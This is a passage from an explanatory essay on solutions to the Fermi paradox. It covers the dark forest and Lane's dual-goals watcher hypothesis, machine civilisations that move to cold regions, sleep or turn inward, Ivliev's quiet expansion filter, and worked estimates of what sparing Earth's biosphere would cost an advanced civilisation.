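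But the calculation assumes that nobody else is watching. An attack might reveal the attacker to an older and stronger civilisation, or leave survivors who trace it and retaliate. Let e be the added probability that A is destroyed because it attacked. The condition becomes

h > 2c/L + 2e

A should attack only if h is above 2.2% when e is 1%, or above about 20% when e is 10%. To show how people respond to threats to their existence, Lane quotes US vice president Dick Cheney, who said in 2001 that the government had to treat a 1% chance of al-Qaeda getting a nuclear weapon as a certainty. A civilisation with that attitude would also have to treat a 1% chance of giving itself away as a certainty, so it could not choose between attacking and hiding on the basis of fear alone.

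Lane accepts that an attack is riskier for a civilisation that arose late. A civilisation that believes it is among the first has few older neighbours to worry about, but later ones may prefer to hide and leave others alone. If they all did so, space would be silent even though no civilisation was attacking others.

Survivors would be a problem for an attacker if the target already had settlements or probes around other stars. Baum and colleagues also mention that slow communication might make interstellar war too hard to coordinate. A machine that carried its orders with it could avoid that problem, and could make retaliation less likely by steering one of the target's own asteroids into the planet so that the disaster looked natural. The argument depends on how small e could become, which nobody knows.

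One point in favour of the dark forest hypothesis is that it can hold even if few civilisations believe in it. As Lane says, a single civilisation that hunts the others puts them all in danger, whether they know it or not. Careful civilisations hide, and the rest are destroyed soon after they start to transmit. A civilisation that used all its star's energy or settled many planets would be easy for the hunter to find, so we should not expect to see one.

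However, hiding is not much use to a living planet. For more than two billion years, oxygen in Earth's air has revealed that there is life here. A civilisation that cared only about its own survival could have sent probes to every such planet and removed possible rivals long before they discovered radio. Lane calls this the hypothesis's "salient weakness". Earth has never hidden, but we are still here, and he takes this as evidence that no ancient civilisation has fully acted on the logic of the dark forest.

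### Lane's watchers

Lane's own proposal, the dual-goals hypothesis, is that the hunters want information as well as survival, which gives them a reason to wait. In his earlier paper, Lane imagines two groups running the search for other life. Defenders care mainly about safety, while Explorers want to learn as much as possible. Defenders would forbid any deliberate signal, but both groups would agree to spy.

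Even weak and primitive planets would be worth spying on. The inventor of Velcro got the idea from burdock seeds that stuck to his socks, and a civilisation whose planet had no hooked seeds might never think of Velcro. A living planet also keeps producing new species, inventions and art, so nobody could collect everything in one visit. By watching many societies develop, the spies might learn to predict which ones will become dangerous.

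Lane describes one way a civilisation might organise this. Self-replicating probes settle in lifeless places throughout the Galaxy, and each observes the planets in its region. If it detects signs of complex life, seasonal farming, city fires or air pollution, it sends a second probe to look more closely. This probe stays hidden, assesses the danger and gathers information. Once the danger exceeds the value of the information, it ends the threat, which Lane writes "may or may not entail extinction". The probe must have the authority to decide for itself, because if its makers lived near the centre of the Galaxy, some 26,000 light years from Earth, it would wait 52,000 years for an answer to a request for permission.

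According to the earlier paper, 50 probes that each launched ten more would need three rounds of copying to occupy the Galaxy's disc, with each probe at the centre of a sphere 100 light years in radius. The numbers don't quite work. The disc has a radius of about 50,000 light years, so the number of spheres needed to cover its area is about

(50,000 / 100)² = 250,000

Three tenfold rounds from 50 probes produce only 50,000. A fourth round would produce 500,000, which is enough to cover the area. But if the disc is about 1,000 light years thick, filling its volume takes nearly 2 million spheres, which requires a fifth round. The mistake barely weakens Lane's case, because each round multiplies the number of probes by ten. His 2025 paper mentions only "hundreds of thousands" of probes.

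The hypothesis explains the quiet sky in much the same way as the dark forest does, and it also explains why we still exist. Lane argues that humanity is not yet a danger to any alien civilisation, so the watchers would still be collecting information. They would not settle many other planets, because an enemy that found one colony could trace the rest, and distant colonies might themselves become rivals.

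Lane believes that his hypothesis avoids the zoo hypothesis's problem of getting every civilisation to obey the same rule. Only one civilisation would be active in each region, and any replacement would have the same two goals and behave in the same way. This doesn't follow as easily as he suggests, because two civilisations could both want safety and knowledge but value them very differently. The one that cared less about knowledge would have destroyed Earth's life long ago. Lane also has to assume that whoever controls a region notices and defeats every newcomer, including any that expands openly.

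### Are the watchers here?

If Lane is right, probes are probably near Earth now. He says the only alternatives are that we are the first spacefaring civilisation in the Galaxy, that earlier ones have disappeared, or that none has reached us yet, and he finds all three improbable. He argues that civilisations should be common, using an estimate that the Galaxy has room for at least 2.8 million of them. But that estimate assumes that life appears on suitable planets and then develops technology within 5 billion years. Nobody knows how often life appears. When Sandberg and colleagues accounted for that uncertainty, they found about an even chance that we are alone in the Galaxy, so we could well be its first spacefaring civilisation.

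Lane hopes to find evidence in reports of unidentified objects in the sky. He illustrates the reasoning with Bayes' theorem, which gives the probability of a hypothesis after new evidence. Let P be the probability, before a report, that alien machines are active on Earth. He assumes a 50% chance of such a report if they are, and uses 5% for the chance that the report is a hoax or a mistake. The probability after the report is

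0.5P / (0.5P + 0.05(1 − P))

This gives 9.2% if P is 1%, and 52.6% if P is 10%. Lane's arithmetic is correct. The report multiplies the odds by ten whatever they were before, so someone who started at one in a million would end up at about one in 100,000.

The 5% is harder to justify. The formula requires the chance of getting such a report if there are no alien machines here, which includes unknown natural or human causes as well as hoaxes and mistakes. The number of sightings also matters. If 1,000 sightings with ordinary causes each had a 5% chance of producing an equally convincing report, we should expect about 50 convincing reports without any aliens. Lane recognises part of the problem, pointing out that people who think aliens unlikely will be more willing to accept an unknown ordinary cause, so the result depends heavily on what they believed at the start.

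He therefore proposes a test that doesn't depend on the starting value. Investigators would rank a representative set of reports by how strongly each supports an alien explanation, then check whether the highest-ranked reports fit his hypothesis. It predicts that hidden watchers would avoid cities, take an interest in the most advanced weapons, seldom return to the same visible place, and appear when people surprise them rather than put on a display.

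The test could mislead, because some of these features also affect how good a report is. Military sites have powerful radar and trained observers, so detailed reports will tend to come from places with advanced weapons whatever the objects are. Investigators would need to compare reports from places that have equally good radar and observers, some with advanced weapons and some without.

### When a watcher would strike

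Lane doesn't turn his balance between danger and information into a formula, but a simple one shows what it depends on. Let L be the value that a watcher places on its own future. Let p be the amount by which a strike now would lower the chance that the target eventually destroys the watcher, and let e be the chance that the strike exposes the watcher and leads to its destruction. C is the cost of the strike and V is the value of the information that would be lost. The watcher should strike only if

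pL > C + eL + V

The figures below are invented. They set L at 1,000,000 and C at 1.

| Target | Threat removed, pL | Exposure, eL | Information lost, V | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A planet of microbes | 1 | 0 | 50 | Spare |
| A species with telescopes but no starships | 10 | 10 | 100 | Spare |
| A species about to launch self-replicating probes | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | Strike |
| A species that has settled 1,000 stars | 100 | 10,000 | 100 | Spare |

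In the last row, it is too late to attack. Destroying one planet would leave the rest of the civilisation intact and angry, so the attacker would remove little of the threat while running a large risk of exposure. A watcher of this kind would leave life alone for billions of years, and most of the danger to a species would fall in the short time between its first rockets and its first settlements around other stars.

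The microbes are safe only because the probe will still be there to strike if they evolve into something worse, so destroying them now removes almost no danger. Suppose instead that the probe is passing through and will not return for hundreds of millions of years. The chance that the planet eventually produces a deadly rival might then be one in 1,000, which would raise the threat removed to 1,000, against total costs of 51. A civilisation that can keep a probe beside every living planet therefore has much less reason to sterilise them than one that can visit each planet only once.

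The value of L matters just as much. If the watcher valued its future 1,000 times as highly, with everything else unchanged, the threat from the microbes would rise from 1 to 1,000 and again exceed the 51 units of cost and lost information. When survival outweighs everything else, C and V hardly count, and the choice depends on whether p is larger than e. Curiosity would then protect a living planet only if Lane's watchers put some limit on the value of their own survival or believed that the information helped them survive. Lane suggests the second, since any detail they missed might be the one they needed against a later threat.

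The watchers might also interfere with a planet covertly instead of destroying it or leaving it alone. Lane expects them to try to control our most advanced weapons if they could do so without open hostility. If they could also sabotage each starship before it left, they would remove much of the danger from the planet and lose little of the information they get from watching it. Their main risk would be that somebody on the planet worked out why the ships kept failing.

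## Machine civilisations with no use for living planets

Brin's berserkers and Lane's watchers both pay close attention to living planets. Other machines might have no interest in these planets, since they would not need air, water or soil and might find all the matter and energy they wanted elsewhere. Anyone who proposes this must still explain why the machines are far away, inactive or too small for us to see.

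### Neither a threat nor a resource

De Visscher (2020), in *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos*, suggests that an artificial intelligence would probably consider an unrelated biological one "neither a threat nor a resource". It would ignore the biological intelligence or study it only out of scientific interest. It would also avoid leaking signals into space, which wastes energy, so its messages to other machines would not reach us. The result would resemble Ball's zoo, but without deliberate concealment.

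De Visscher supports this with a simulation of the Drake equation. He uses the method of Sandberg, Drexler and Ord and most of their parameter ranges, but calculates the numbers of biological and artificial intelligences we could detect in the Galaxy separately. He assumes that many biological civilisations never create an AI, but in two of his three scenarios he also assumes that AIs usually last much longer than their makers.

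| Median lifetime assumed | Galaxy dominated by AI | Dominated by biological intelligence | Empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological 1,000 years, AI 1 million years | 48.2% | 15.7% | 36.1% |
| Both 1 million years | 48.0% | 29.1% | 22.9% |
| Biological 1,000 years, AI 100 million years | 75.0% | 3.4% | 21.6% |

For the observable universe, AI dominates in more than 99% of the draws in every scenario.

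This result depends largely on the rule for deciding which kind dominates. If a simulated galaxy has more than one detectable AI, De Visscher counts it as dominated by AI, however many biological civilisations it also has. When both kinds have the same lifetime, the median is 68 biological civilisations and 0.7 AIs, yet AI still dominates more often. With the opposite rule, biological intelligence would dominate more than half of those galaxies and AI at most 27%.

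He defends the rule by arguing that AIs would spread much faster. To survive disasters such as exploding stars, he argues, they would make jumps of perhaps tens of thousands of light years and fill in the gaps later. That is plausible, but the simulation assumes it without testing it.

The low share of empty galaxies also depends partly on an assumption. De Visscher uses a much narrower range for the likelihood of life beginning than Sandberg, Drexler and Ord did, because he considers a theory untestable if it needs a universe far larger than the one we can see. When he tries much lower chances of life, about 95% of galaxies are empty, and AI leads biological intelligence by only 3.5% of galaxies to 1.5%.

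The simulation does not model how machines treat living planets, which De Visscher discusses separately and calls speculative. His story begins with a civilisation that sends out self-replicating machines to find habitable planets and make them suitable for its own species. For nearly all of its history, Earth was habitable and had no intelligent inhabitants. Such machines would have had a good reason to come here, so they could have ignored Earth only if they had since lost interest in their original task.

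### Moving to colder places

Machines might stay away because computers work more efficiently in the cold. The reason is Landauer's limit, which the physicist Rolf Landauer described in 1961. To erase a bit, a computer must reset a memory cell to zero whatever the cell held before. Two possible states become one, and the disorder this removes from the memory must go somewhere else, usually into the surroundings as heat. At a temperature T, measured in kelvin above absolute zero, erasing one bit costs at least

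E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At room temperature, about 300 K, a joule can erase at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits. At 2.7 K, the temperature of the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang, it can erase about 110 times as many.

*Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI* (Ćirković and Bradbury, 2006) concludes that advanced civilisations will tend to move towards the edge of the Galaxy, where there is less starlight to warm their computers and colder computers can do more per joule. At distances so great that the Galaxy acts like a single point of light, the temperature is proportional to 1/√R, where R is the distance from the centre. Computing per joule is then proportional to √R, so doubling the distance increases it by 41%.

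The outskirts have other advantages for a machine. Beyond about 50,000 light years from the centre, roughly twice the Sun's distance, exploding stars do little damage. The gas there has passed through fewer stars, so more of its original hydrogen is left as fuel. Matter becomes scarce even farther out, which limits how far it makes sense to go.

If Ćirković and Bradbury are right, advanced civilisations resemble city-states more than empires. They would be compact, waste little energy and live far from the nearby stars where radio searches have concentrated. They would also have left the warmer, busier parts of the Galaxy where living planets form.

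However, crossing the Galaxy would improve efficiency only a little. The energy densities that Ćirković and Bradbury give imply that starlight and background radiation together would keep a large black object between the stars near the Sun at about 3.5 K, compared with 2.7 K for the background alone. A computer already there would therefore gain less than 30% by moving to the darkest place available, and less still if its own waste heat kept it warm. A computer at room temperature could become up to 86 times as efficient just by moving away from its star and cooling to 3.5 K. Safety from exploding stars is probably a better reason to travel to the Galaxy's edge.

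Ćirković and Bradbury rely on eight assumptions, most of them about physics and astronomy. The last, which they recognise as the most controversial, is that all advanced civilisations will try to process information as efficiently as possible. They argue that a civilisation devoted to pleasure would want this as much as one devoted to great achievements. Even so, a civilisation could use its energy efficiently and still want more of it.

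### Waiting for a colder universe

The background radiation cools as the universe expands, so a machine could wait for its surroundings to get colder. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, propose that advanced civilisations are mostly dormant for this reason. They call this aestivation, the word for sleeping through a hot summer.

In about 1.4 trillion years, the universe should cool to a minimum temperature of around 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ K, set by its accelerating expansion. By Landauer's limit, a joule could then erase 10³⁰ times as many bits as it can today. The energy in Earth's mass could then power more computing than all the energy in the observable universe could now. A practical machine might stop waiting after some 270 billion years, when the universe should reach about 10⁻⁸ K, because below that temperature quantum effects cause more memory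 errors than heat does. Waiting that long would still multiply the computing it could do with the same energy by nearly 300 million.

A civilisation that slept at home would not explain the Fermi paradox, because neighbours that stayed active would still be visible. Sandberg and colleagues therefore assume that the sleepers first spread over a large region and then leave machines to guard it. These machines would stop newcomers from wasting the region's resources, for example by preventing them from launching self-replicating probes. This would also make younger civilisations behave alike even if their values differed.

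The guards would have to work for hundreds of billions of years. Sandberg and colleagues refer to a proof that a system can have a real chance of lasting forever if it slowly adds backup copies. Suppose that each copy has a 50% chance of failing in each period, independently of the others, and that the survivors replace any that fail. Let the number of copies in period t be

n = 2 log₂(t + 1)

rounded up to a whole number. The chance that they all fail in that period is then at most 1/(t + 1)². This shrinks so quickly that the chance of never losing every copy is at least 50%, even over infinite time. After a million periods, the system needs only 40 copies. A fault that all the copies shared would defeat this plan.

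Sleepers would lose little by sparing Earth. It will probably become uninhabitable for complex life in about a billion years, long before they wake, so they could let life there end naturally and use the matter afterwards. They could also leave the stars burning. A typical star turns only about 0.07% of its mass into light over its lifetime, a small loss for a civilisation that can later convert the rest into energy. A species would be most likely to get their attention if it was about to spread.

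### Why there may be no reason to wait

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, argue that the calculation rests on a mistake about what erasing a bit uses up. They checked their summary of the argument with Sandberg, who agreed it was fair.

Erasing a bit moves disorder, or entropy, out of a memory. If the only place to put it is the background radiation, the cost in energy depends on that radiation's temperature, and waiting helps. But the universe today is full of other places to put it. A hot object and a cold object, for example, can run an engine that clears a memory and moves the entropy into the colder one. The process can continue until both are at the same temperature. The number of bits it can erase is

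N = (S_max − S) / (k ln 2)

where S is the entropy of the two objects at the start and S_max is the most they can hold with the energy they have. The temperature of the background radiation does not appear in the formula. Erasing the bits now uses up no more of this capacity than erasing them in a trillion years.

Waiting begins to help only when a civilisation has brought all the matter it can reach to the same temperature. If that matter has a temperature T_R and a fixed heat capacity C, and the background has cooled to T, the difference between them can erase

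N = (C / (k ln 2)) × (T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T))

bits. When the background is ten times colder than the matter, the part in large brackets is 6.7, and when it is 100 times colder, it is 94. A civilisation that used each tiny difference as soon as it appeared would get almost nothing, so patience would pay.

Even then, Bennett and colleagues describe a way to avoid waiting. A civilisation could trap some of the background radiation in large insulated containers and use them as new places to put entropy, for as long as there was unclaimed matter to build them from. The cooling of the universe would then give it another reason to claim as much matter as possible, including matter that seems useless.

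This is a serious problem for the idea that civilisations are sleeping so that they can compute more later. Bennett and colleagues warn that their model is simple, and that a more realistic treatment of the expanding universe might undermine both this idea and their objection to it. But unless such a treatment restores the benefit of waiting, a civilisation that wants to compute as much as possible should be active now, taking control of stars and gas that we see in their natural state.

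### Turning inward

Machines might also stay away because spreading out would slow communication between their parts. Light travels 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second. If a machine in our solar system took one step of thought in that time, sending a question to a copy of itself at Proxima Centauri and getting an answer would take about 270 million billion steps. Ćirković and Bradbury suggest that a highly integrated mind would gain nothing from scattering pieces of itself across the Galaxy, except perhaps simple probes.

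Smart (2012), in *The transcension hypothesis*, goes much further, proposing that every sufficiently advanced civilisation eventually moves into "inner space", meaning ever smaller, denser and more efficient forms of computing. In Centauri Dreams' *The Goodness of the Universe* (2021), he describes the end point as something like a black hole, from which a civilisation might meet all the others that had done the same. Such a civilisation would have no use for living planets, except perhaps when it was young.

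Smart expects this to happen almost everywhere because he thinks civilisations develop much as embryos do, in the way that identical twins differ in many details but pass through the same stages. In a passage quoted in Mind Matters' *The Aliens Exist—But Evolved Into Virtual Reality at a Nanoscale* (2020), he calls civilisations that stay in ordinary space "developmental failures" and expects them to be very rare. We might still see a few brief broadcasts or small engineering projects by young civilisations.

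The comparison with embryos is doubtful. An embryo develops reliably because it carries genes that natural selection has tested over many generations. We know of nothing similar that would guide a civilisation, and we have only one civilisation to study. The idea that different civilisations could meet through black holes is even more speculative.

A civilisation could also keep its main computer the size of a city and still launch probes to gather material, watch for danger or carry copies of its knowledge. Smart's hypothesis works only if the civilisation prefers to put all its effort into its inner world.

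### Machines without ambition

Machines might not want to spread, as Rees and Livio suggest in Scientific American. They imagine machines that spend a billion years in quiet contemplation. They also expect machines to live in deep space, since machines may prefer zero gravity for building large structures. Such machines would have little reason to visit a planet's surface, but they could build structures that we would notice, and Rees and Livio recommend looking for them.

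The mathematician Daniel Vallstrom reaches a similar conclusion to Rees and Livio, although he assumes that natural selection would shape machines and they assume it would not. According to *Why don't we see robotic civilizations rapidly expanding across the universe?* (2023), he argues in a 2022 preprint that evolution would favour AIs that cooperate. He adds that each extra unit of material is worth less than the one before, so AIs may have no incentive to settle a whole galaxy.

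If the value of resources rises with their logarithm, going from one star to ten would be worth as much as going from 30 billion stars to 300 billion. Each of the last stars would then add almost no value. However, a civilisation that had already launched self-replicating probes would need almost no resources to gain those stars. It would leave them alone only if it cared about some other drawback, such as the danger of losing control.

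Vallstrom also doubts that evolution favours rapid reproduction. Animals that breed too fast can run out of food, and human births have been falling even as people have gained resources. He adds that a growing population soon fills the space around it, so only those at the edge can find new room. This rules out endless exponential growth, but Tipler's calculation doesn't depend on it, because his frontier moves at a constant speed.

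Vallstrom sees little reason for advanced AIs to contact us, and says we would not blame them for failing to help the dinosaurs. But he also thinks they might worry about the distant future of the universe and gather clusters of galaxies to prepare for it. An AI that does this does not seem content with what it has. If concern for its survival can justify moving galaxies, it could also justify collecting the matter around the Sun.

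The astronomer Sergey Popov gives a different reason in a May 2026 article for the Russian science newspaper *Troitsky Variant*. According to *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, Popov expects civilisations to become so complex that they leave their most important decisions to AI. Humans dream of settling the Galaxy largely for prestige or romance. A rational AI would not share these motives and might cancel the project.

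That prediction is reasonable for flags and crewed starships, but how rational a plan is depends on the planner's goals. An AI with no interest in glory might still want materials, knowledge or insurance against disaster, and its makers could have given it a love of exploration.

### Probes that seem too dangerous to build

A civilisation might want to explore the Galaxy but decide that self-replicating probes were too dangerous to build, as Sagan and Newman suggested in their reply to Tipler. The machines that could have reached Earth would then not exist.

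The economist Sergey Ivliev replies in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* that the danger is a reason to control replication, not to give up on probes. He imagines a civilisation that launches one probe a year for 10,000 years, each to a different star within about 100 light years. Each successful probe then builds only two or three others. Growing from 10,000 probes to a billion would take 11 to 17 generations. This leaves far fewer opportunities for copying errors than the 20,000 generations that Tipler's probes would need to cross the Galaxy in short hops, although each hop in Ivliev's scheme would have to be much longer.

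A civilisation could even explore without any replication. Ivliev's example is a probe with a mass of 10 kilograms that travels at 1% of the speed of light. Its kinetic energy is

½mv² = ½ × 10 × (3 × 10⁶)² = 4.5 × 10¹³ joules

or about as much as the sunlight that falls on a square kilometre near Earth in nine hours. Sending one such probe to each of the Galaxy's 300 billion stars would take 1.35 × 10²⁵ joules, which the Sun gives off in less than a twentieth of a second. The probes together would have about the mass of an asteroid 1.3 kilometres wide.

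The actual requirements would be higher, because no launcher is perfectly efficient and the probes would have to work after journeys of up to 10 million years. The probes would also need a way to slow down, or they would cross the region inside Neptune's orbit in about five weeks and never return. Still, fear of replicators alone cannot explain why a civilisation with the resources of a whole star never sent anything here.

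### The quiet expansion filter

Ivliev thinks most of the reasons for staying at home fail once a civilisation reaches what he calls autonomous AI-cosmoindustry. Such a civilisation can run and extend its industry beyond its home planet with little help from living beings. This requires AI that can plan over long periods, robots that can build and repair, and the ability to turn local materials into supplies and important components. It also requires computers that can run for centuries and a way to launch probes to other stars. He guesses that humanity is 50 to 200 years from this threshold.

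He lists six motives for sending probes after that point:

- to survive a disaster at home;
- to preserve knowledge;
- to observe other planets closely;
- to preserve living things, for example as embryos or genetic information;
- to keep backup computers;
- to have options whose value is not yet clear.

None of these requires an empire or even a visible presence. A probe could weigh little, stay dormant most of the time and avoid living planets. In Ivliev's view, a civilisation might use most of its resources for computing at home, as Smart suggests, or save them for later, and still spare the small amount needed to send out a few probes.

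Machines that expand quietly could escape detection by our telescopes, but Ivliev does not conclude that they are here. If such civilisations had been common billions of years ago, he would expect us to have found at least a few old probes or signs of mining in or near the Solar System. He considers several reasons why we have not: the probes might be more thinly spread than he expects or too small for us to have found, or every civilisation might refuse to send them. He prefers the explanation that no old civilisation of this kind arose close enough to reach us, because it doesn't require many separate civilisations to make the same choice.

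So Ivliev proposes a Great Filter that acts before the threshold. It could be the difficulty of controlling AI, or of keeping a civilisation stable long enough to build industry in space. Either of these, or an earlier filter such as the origin of life, would leave the Solar System equally empty, so his argument cannot show which filter is responsible. It also depends on how well we have searched for small artefacts, and we have not yet searched very well.

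### How many backups are worth having

Ivliev expresses the case for sending probes as a simple condition:

pV > c

Here V is the value a civilisation places on its long-term survival and on preserving its knowledge and living heritage, c is the share of its energy budget that the probes use, and p is the chance per billion years of a disaster that would destroy a civilisation living in one place. Since c is tiny, he concludes that even a small p is enough.

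However, the condition should use Δp, the amount by which the probes reduce the risk, rather than p, the risk itself. An archive drifting between the stars does not save a civilisation unless it can rebuild that civilisation or somebody finds it. Even a working copy might not help if the disaster is a war that spreads to it or a software fault it shares with the original.

Probes can also create new risks. A distant copy might change its aims and return as an enemy, or it might reveal its makers to someone dangerous. If r is the added chance of destruction from these causes, and c is measured in the same units as V, the condition becomes

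(Δp − r)V > c

When V is very large, the cost hardly matters, but the probes are worthwhile only if they remove more risk than they add. Suppose a civilisation has a 1% chance of a fatal disaster at home, and a distant copy would save it in one case out of ten. Then Δp is 0.1%. If the copy has a 0.2% chance of bringing disaster, a cautious civilisation should not send it, even though sending it would satisfy Ivliev's original condition.

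The two risks depend on what the probe can do. A sealed archive is unlikely to become a rival, but it is poor insurance. A factory that could rebuild the whole civilisation is much better insurance, but it is also much more dangerous if its aims change.

The benefit also shrinks quickly with each additional copy. If each of n sites has an independent chance q of being destroyed in some period, the chance of losing all of them is qⁿ. Adding another site reduces this by

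qⁿ(1 − q)

If q, each site's chance of destruction, is 1%, the second site removes about 0.99 percentage points of risk, the third about 0.0099 and the fourth about 0.000099. If each new site also adds even a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, the civilisation should stop at three. With the same added risk but q at 50%, it should stop at 19. Since an exploding star could destroy several neighbouring sites, the civilisation might place them thousands of light years apart, but it would still need only a tiny fraction of the Galaxy's 300 billion stars.

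A civilisation that wants to survive, preserve its knowledge or keep backup computers therefore has good reason to leave home but little reason to visit every star, since a few well-placed copies provide most of the protection. Observation is a stronger reason to visit many stars, because each living planet has its own history. Machines that wanted to observe living planets would probably have sent something to Earth, while machines with no interest in them could have placed all their backups around other stars.

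## What a biosphere is worth and what sparing it would cost

Tipler thought powerful machines would leave us alone because resources are abundant. Whether he was right depends on which resources the machines are short of. Earth has organic matter, water, sunlight, rock and metal, and its life carries information that exists nowhere else.

### Living matter and water

*The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) estimates that living things on Earth contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon. Plants hold 450 billion tonnes of it, bacteria 70 billion and animals 2 billion. The total could be wrong by a factor of 1.7 in either direction.

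Asteroids contain far more carbon than Earth's biosphere. Pitjeva and Pitjev (2018) used the motions of planets and spacecraft to calculate that the main asteroid belt has about 0.04% of Earth's mass, or 2.4 × 10²¹ kilograms (*Masses of the Main Asteroid Belt and the Kuiper Belt*). According to *Composition of Solar System Small Bodies* (2016), dark "C-complex" asteroids make up about 60% of that mass. Their carbon content is uncertain. The *OSIRIS-REx Sample Analysis Plan* (2023) gives an expected organic carbon content of more than 1% by weight for Bennu, an asteroid from which NASA collected samples. *Water abundance at the surface of C-complex main-belt asteroids* (2020) gives about 9.4% for the surface of Ceres, the largest asteroid, if its organic matter resembles the soluble compounds found in meteorites.

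If C-complex asteroids are typically 1% carbon by mass, together they hold about 26,000 times as much carbon as all life on Earth. At 9.4%, they hold about 245,000 times as much. Even at 1%, a single asteroid 40 kilometres wide would hold as much carbon as the whole biosphere. Nitrogen is available too. *Abundant ammonia and nitrogen-rich soluble organic matter* (Glavin, Dworkin and colleagues, 2025) reports both in samples from the asteroid Bennu.

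Machines could also burn living matter for energy. Soares, in *But why would the AI kill us?*, says from memory that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area. The planet-wide average is lower. Dry plant matter is about half carbon and releases some 18 million joules per kilogram, so burning everything alive would release about 2 × 10²² joules. Earth receives that much energy from sunlight in little more than a day, and the Sun emits that much in about a twenty-thousandth of a second.

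Water is the part of the biosphere that the asteroid belt could not easily replace. Earth has about 1.4 × 10²¹ kilograms of it, more than half the mass of the entire belt. But according to Pitjeva and Pitjev, the Kuiper belt, a ring of icy bodies beyond Neptune, is almost 50 times as massive as the asteroid belt, or about 80 times as massive as the oceans.

### Sunlight

Earth blocks sunlight over a disc of radius R, while the light at Earth's distance d from the Sun has spread over a whole sphere. The share that Earth intercepts is

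f = πR² / 4πd² = (R/2d)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

or one part in 2.2 billion. Suppose machines surrounded the Sun with a Dyson swarm, a vast number of orbiting solar collectors, and left a gap for Earth's sunlight. Each year they would lose as much energy as the Sun gives off in 14 thousandths of a second. Over the billion years or so for which Earth should stay habitable for complex life, they would lose about five and a half months of the Sun's output.

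The gap would take some effort to maintain. Collectors closer to the Sun must orbit faster than Earth, so a gap would not naturally stay in line with the planet, as *To a powerful AI, wouldn’t preserving humans be a negligible expense?* points out on If Anyone Builds It, the website accompanying a book by Soares and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. The collectors' infrared radiation could also overheat Earth. If they turned all their energy into heat and radiated it evenly, Earth would receive its normal sunlight through the gap and about as much energy again as infrared. Doubling the energy a planet absorbs raises its absolute temperature by a factor of 2^(1/4), or 19%. Ignoring the greenhouse effect, Earth would warm from 255 K to about 303 K, a rise of nearly 50 degrees. The machines would have to aim their heat elsewhere or shade Earth from it, which should be a minor task if they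 can enclose a star.

They would not need Earth's rock to build the swarm either. A complete sphere of collectors at Earth's distance from the Sun, weighing one kilogram per square metre, would have a mass of 2.8 × 10²³ kilograms, which is less than the mass of Mercury alone.

### Rock and metal

Sparing Earth becomes a large sacrifice if the machines need solid material. Based on masses listed by the University of Rochester, Earth has only 0.2% of the combined mass of the eight planets, but half the mass of the four rocky ones. Most of the eight planets' mass is in Jupiter and Saturn, which consist largely of hydrogen and helium.

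Earth's material is also relatively hard to remove. The energy needed to lift a kilogram off a planet is proportional to the square of the escape speed, which is 11.2 kilometres per second for Earth and 4.3 for Mercury. Lifting the first kilogram off Earth therefore takes almost seven times as much energy as lifting the first off Mercury, and lifting one off an asteroid takes far less than either.

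The Sun would be a much larger source of material if the machines could mine it. *On Eating the Sun* notes that the Sun holds the vast majority of the mass within four light years of us. It has 333,000 times Earth's mass, and a little over 1% of that is elements heavier than helium. Machines that could extract all of these elements would get more than 3,000 times Earth's mass in material.

| What the machines are short of | What they would give up by sparing Earth |
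|---|---|
| Carbon | Less than 0.004% of what the asteroids hold |
| Sunlight | 0.000000045% |
| Mass of any kind, from the planets | 0.2% |
| Rock and metal, from the rocky planets | 50% |
| Heavy elements, from the Sun | Less than 0.03% of what the Sun holds |

These are shares of one planetary system. If one system in 1,000 had a living planet, and each living planet had half the rock in its system, a civilisation spread across the Galaxy could spare them all by giving up about 0.05% of its rock.

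### Information

Fogg and Lampton treated knowledge as the scarce resource for an advanced civilisation. How much knowledge a biosphere holds depends on what counts as new. Landenmark, Forgan and Cockell (2015), in *An Estimate of the Total DNA in the Biosphere*, estimated that living things contain 5.3 × 10³⁷ base pairs, the units in which DNA stores information. At two bits per pair, that is about 10³⁸ bits.

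The estimate counts every copy of a genome as unique. Landenmark and colleagues defend this by arguing that even identical organisms interact differently with their surroundings. But a machine compiling an archive would gain almost nothing from a second identical genome, so the number of distinct genomes matters more. The genomes of 10 million plant and animal species, at 5 billion base pairs each, would take up about 12 million gigabytes.

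Estimates of the number of kinds of microbe range from 10⁶ to 10²³, according to *Biodiversity restated*. The average microbial genome has 3.2 million base pairs, or about 0.8 megabytes. A trillion different genomes would take up 0.8 exabytes, about one part in 40,000 of the 33 zettabytes of data that, according to *DNA Data Storage*, the world had stored by 2018. As DNA, one copy of each would weigh about 3 milligrams in total. Even 10²³ genomes, the top of the range, would weigh only about 330 tonnes, less than an asteroid ten metres wide.

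A record of ecological history would be compact too. A probe that counted 1,000 species in every square kilometre of Earth once a year, using four bytes for each count, would have recorded 2 terabytes a year, or about 8 zettabytes over four billion years. However, the probe would have had to be here for all that time. A visitor arriving today could copy genomes, scan organisms and dig up fossils, but it could not recover the behaviour of most extinct animals.

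Genomes also change slowly. At a typical rate of about one change per billion base pairs each year, a lineage changes at about 0.1% of its base pairs in a million years. A probe could therefore follow most genetic evolution by sampling once every million years. Following technological history would take almost constant observation, because a probe sampling once every million years would have had only about a 1% chance of catching any of the 12,000 years since humans took up farming.

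Once the machines have copied everything they can, the only information left to protect is what the planet will produce in the future. Suppose that this is initially worth v₀ a year and that its value falls exponentially, with a time constant τ, because later species and ecosystems resemble ones already on record. If sparing the planet costs c a year, preservation stops paying after a time

t = τ ln(v₀/c)

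Suppose, for example, that new information is initially worth a millionth of a civilisation's income and τ is 100 million years. If preserving Earth means giving up only sunlight, c is 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of that income and preservation is worthwhile for about 770 million years. If the civilisation is short of rock and Earth could add even 1% to its income, preservation is never worthwhile. A planet could also lose its protection when the machines run out of rock elsewhere, even if its life is still just as interesting.

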